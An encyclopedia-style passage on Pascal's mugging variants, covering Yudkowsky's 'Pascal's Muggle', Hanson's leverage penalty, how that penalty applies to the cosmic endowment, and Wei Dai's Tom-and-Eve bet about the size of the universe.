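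In "Pascal's Muggle" (2013), Yudkowsky considered a finite version. A stranger claims to have powers from outside our universe and offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. Even a one-in-a-googol chance that he is telling the truth makes the offer look irresistible. Hanson had suggested a probability penalty for such claims. If *N* people exist, few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so the starting probability of being in that position should be about 1/*N*. Multiplying *N* lives by 1/*N* gives about one life, so the huge number of lives no longer makes the offer irresistible.

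However, the penalty would prevent a person from ever believing the stranger, whatever happened. If he snapped his fingers and a giant image of him filled the sky, a sensible person would begin to take him seriously. But overcoming odds of 10^(10^100) to one takes about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, again far more than the universe could hold, so a person applying the penalty would have to keep calling him a fraud. Similarly, a physicist who found good experimental evidence for almost unlimited computing power would have to reject it because of how many lives that power could support.

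The penalty is much easier to overcome for the cosmic endowment. If ten billion people now living could affect 10^58 future lives, each could affect about 10^48. Overcoming odds of 10^48 to one takes only about 160 bits of evidence, and ordinary observation supplies far more. Yudkowsky also denied that his concern about AI was a bet on a tiny probability, because he thought the chance of disaster was large.

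In 2014, the programmer Wei Dai asked whether the potential of our universe might be too small to care about. He imagined Tom, who wants as many good lives as possible, and Eve, who cares mostly about herself. Neither knows yet whether the universe allows about 10^120 operations or an incomparably larger number. They could both gain from a bet in which Tom gives Eve his whole fortune if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve gives Tom a smaller sum if it turns out to be large. Tom accepts because extra money matters much more to him in the large universe. Dai suggested that a person who is unsure about ethics is partly like Tom and partly like Eve. Such a person might owe more to their self-interested side after learning that the universe is probably small.
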